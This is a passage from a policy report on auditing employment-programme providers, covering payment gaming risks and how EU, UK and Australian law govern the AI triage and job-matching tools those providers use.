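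Wage thresholds can also create a new reason to select clients. At present, a Swedish provider can claim the full payment for a part-time job if the client wants no more hours. Under the planned thresholds, the provider would get only half for a disabled client who wants to work 70% of full time and earns 19,600 kronor a month, in a job that pays 28,000 full time. It would get the full payment for an engineer who works half time for 22,000. A commissioner that adopts wage thresholds should lower them for clients who can work only limited hours, and should set each client's limit before the client meets the provider.

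#### Jobs that exist only to trigger a payment

Auditors can use tax records to detect a forged certificate, but not a real job that an employer created only to earn the provider its payment. Arbetsförmedlingen sees this as a risk of much higher outcome payments. The tax check still makes such arrangements expensive. Six months' wages at 22,000 kronor a month come to 132,000 kronor before payroll taxes, while the full payment for the hardest level is 38,000, so the scheme would lose money unless the client's work was worth most of the wage. But if a government wage subsidy covered 80%, the employer's share would be only 26,400 kronor, and the employer and provider could split a profit. Auditors should therefore look first at subsidised jobs with employers that take many clients from a single provider.

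An auditor can also check when clients leave their jobs. About 80% of Swedish clients who reach the three-month payment also reach the six-month one. If 40 of a provider's clients reach three months and only 20 of them reach six, when 32 would be expected, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Seasonal work might explain it, so before demanding any money back, the auditor should ask which jobs ended.

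Most of the cost of matching is in setting up a lawful data link, after which a computer can check every payment. Self-employment, undeclared work and jobs abroad will be missing from the pay reports and need separate evidence. Tax data also cannot show whether a client would have found the job alone, so a provider that selected only clients who needed no help would pass this test with no errors.

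### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the most detailed law on these tools, but its duties for them will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". In an employment programme, the contractor is normally the deployer, and it is also the provider if it built the tool itself.

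The Act's strictest rules short of a ban apply to a list of "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, suggest that most triage and job-matching tools would count as high-risk. One listed use is deciding who gets essential public services. The draft includes employment and training among those services, and treats the level of service a person receives as part of the decision. Its closest example is a system that divides limited hours of home care among people who are all entitled to it, much as a tool might divide advisers' hours among clients.

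The listed use covers systems that operate "on behalf of" a public authority, and under the draft this includes private companies to which the authority has outsourced the work. Job-matching tools fall under a separate heading, recruitment, which applies to any user. The draft classes a system as high-risk if an employment agency's caseworkers use it to rank candidates for vacancies or to suggest vacancies to jobseekers, but not if jobseekers run it themselves and nobody else sees the results.

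#### Exemptions and gaps

A system can avoid the high-risk label if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as extracting information from CVs into a searchable database. This exemption does not cover systems that score or rank people, and it never covers systems that profile them. Requiring staff to approve each recommendation does not change the classification. Splitting a tool into a summariser and a ranker does not change it either, because the Commission would assess the two together. An auditor's software would probably be exempt if it only looked for patterns in completed, anonymised decisions.

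The classification depends on the purpose the developer intended, so a general chatbot is not high-risk just because a manager could ask it to rank clients. If a contractor does use it that way, the contractor can count as the developer under the Act and take on the developer's much heavier duties. An auditor would first have to discover that the chatbot had been used to rank clients.

Under the EU AI Act, the deployer of a high-risk tool must arrange competent human oversight, monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell clients that it is in use. Private companies that provide public services must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Clients can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. These duties would help an auditor, but logs kept for only six months would be deleted too early to link a client's score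 to a job that must last half a year. The Act also does not require anyone to compare the hours of help that high and low scorers receive.

The Act exempts a high-risk system that was on the market before December 2027 until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, a deadline that the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists separately. But the wording of that deadline covers use "by public authorities" and doesn't mention use on their behalf, so read literally, it might not cover an older tool sold only to private contractors. A commissioner that signs a five-year contract in 2027 should therefore write the Act's duties into it.

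### Automated decisions under data protection law

Data protection law already applies. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for consent, contracts and specific laws. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever takes the final decision draws strongly on the score. Many organisations had assumed that a score was outside the rule if a person took the final decision.

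Later that month Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to the score that the country's employment service had used to sort jobseekers into three groups. It sent the case back to a lower court to examine how far staff relied on the score in practice. A court could answer that question from the records the audit requires, because they show how often advisers departed from the tool's recommendation.

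It is less certain whether getting a monthly phone call instead of a weekly meeting is a "similarly significant" effect. There is a good argument that it is for someone who may lose benefits or stay unemployed for another year, but a provider could argue that the client still receives the service.

The UK loosened its version of the rule with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more decisions by software alone as long as the organisation informs the person, hears their objections and provides a human review on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, including health conditions, which are often among the most useful predictors for triage tools.

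### Equality and transparency duties in Britain

The Equality Act 2010 is more useful to a British auditor than the data protection rules. A provider that gives disabled clients less help because of something connected with their disability may be discriminating unlawfully unless it can justify the difference. A court would want to see evidence such as the comparison of hours and the paired records.

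Public authorities also have a duty to consider how their policies affect people with protected characteristics, such as disability, age and race. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court accepted that this was understandable but held that the police still had to meet their duty. DWP would be in a similar position if a Restart provider refused to let anyone examine its tool. The duty also applies to private bodies when they carry out public functions, though it is debatable whether running an employment programme counts as one.

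The government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central departments to publish a description of tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. The requirement is government policy rather than statute, and it does not bind departments' contractors. A provider's own triage tool may therefore be missing from the published records unless the commissioner requires the provider to supply an entry.

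### Australian rules

Australia relies mainly on DEWR's advance approval of each use of AI. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's general guide to automated decision-making also advises agencies to keep an audit trail that lets a reviewer reconstruct how a system reached a decision.

From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations to explain in their privacy policies when software uses personal information to make, or contribute substantially to, decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. This will help an auditor find undeclared tools by comparing a provider's privacy policy with its list of approved uses. It will help individual clients less, because a privacy policy describes kinds of decisions and does not show a client's own score. DEWR could also make the comparison of hours part of its yearly review of approved uses.
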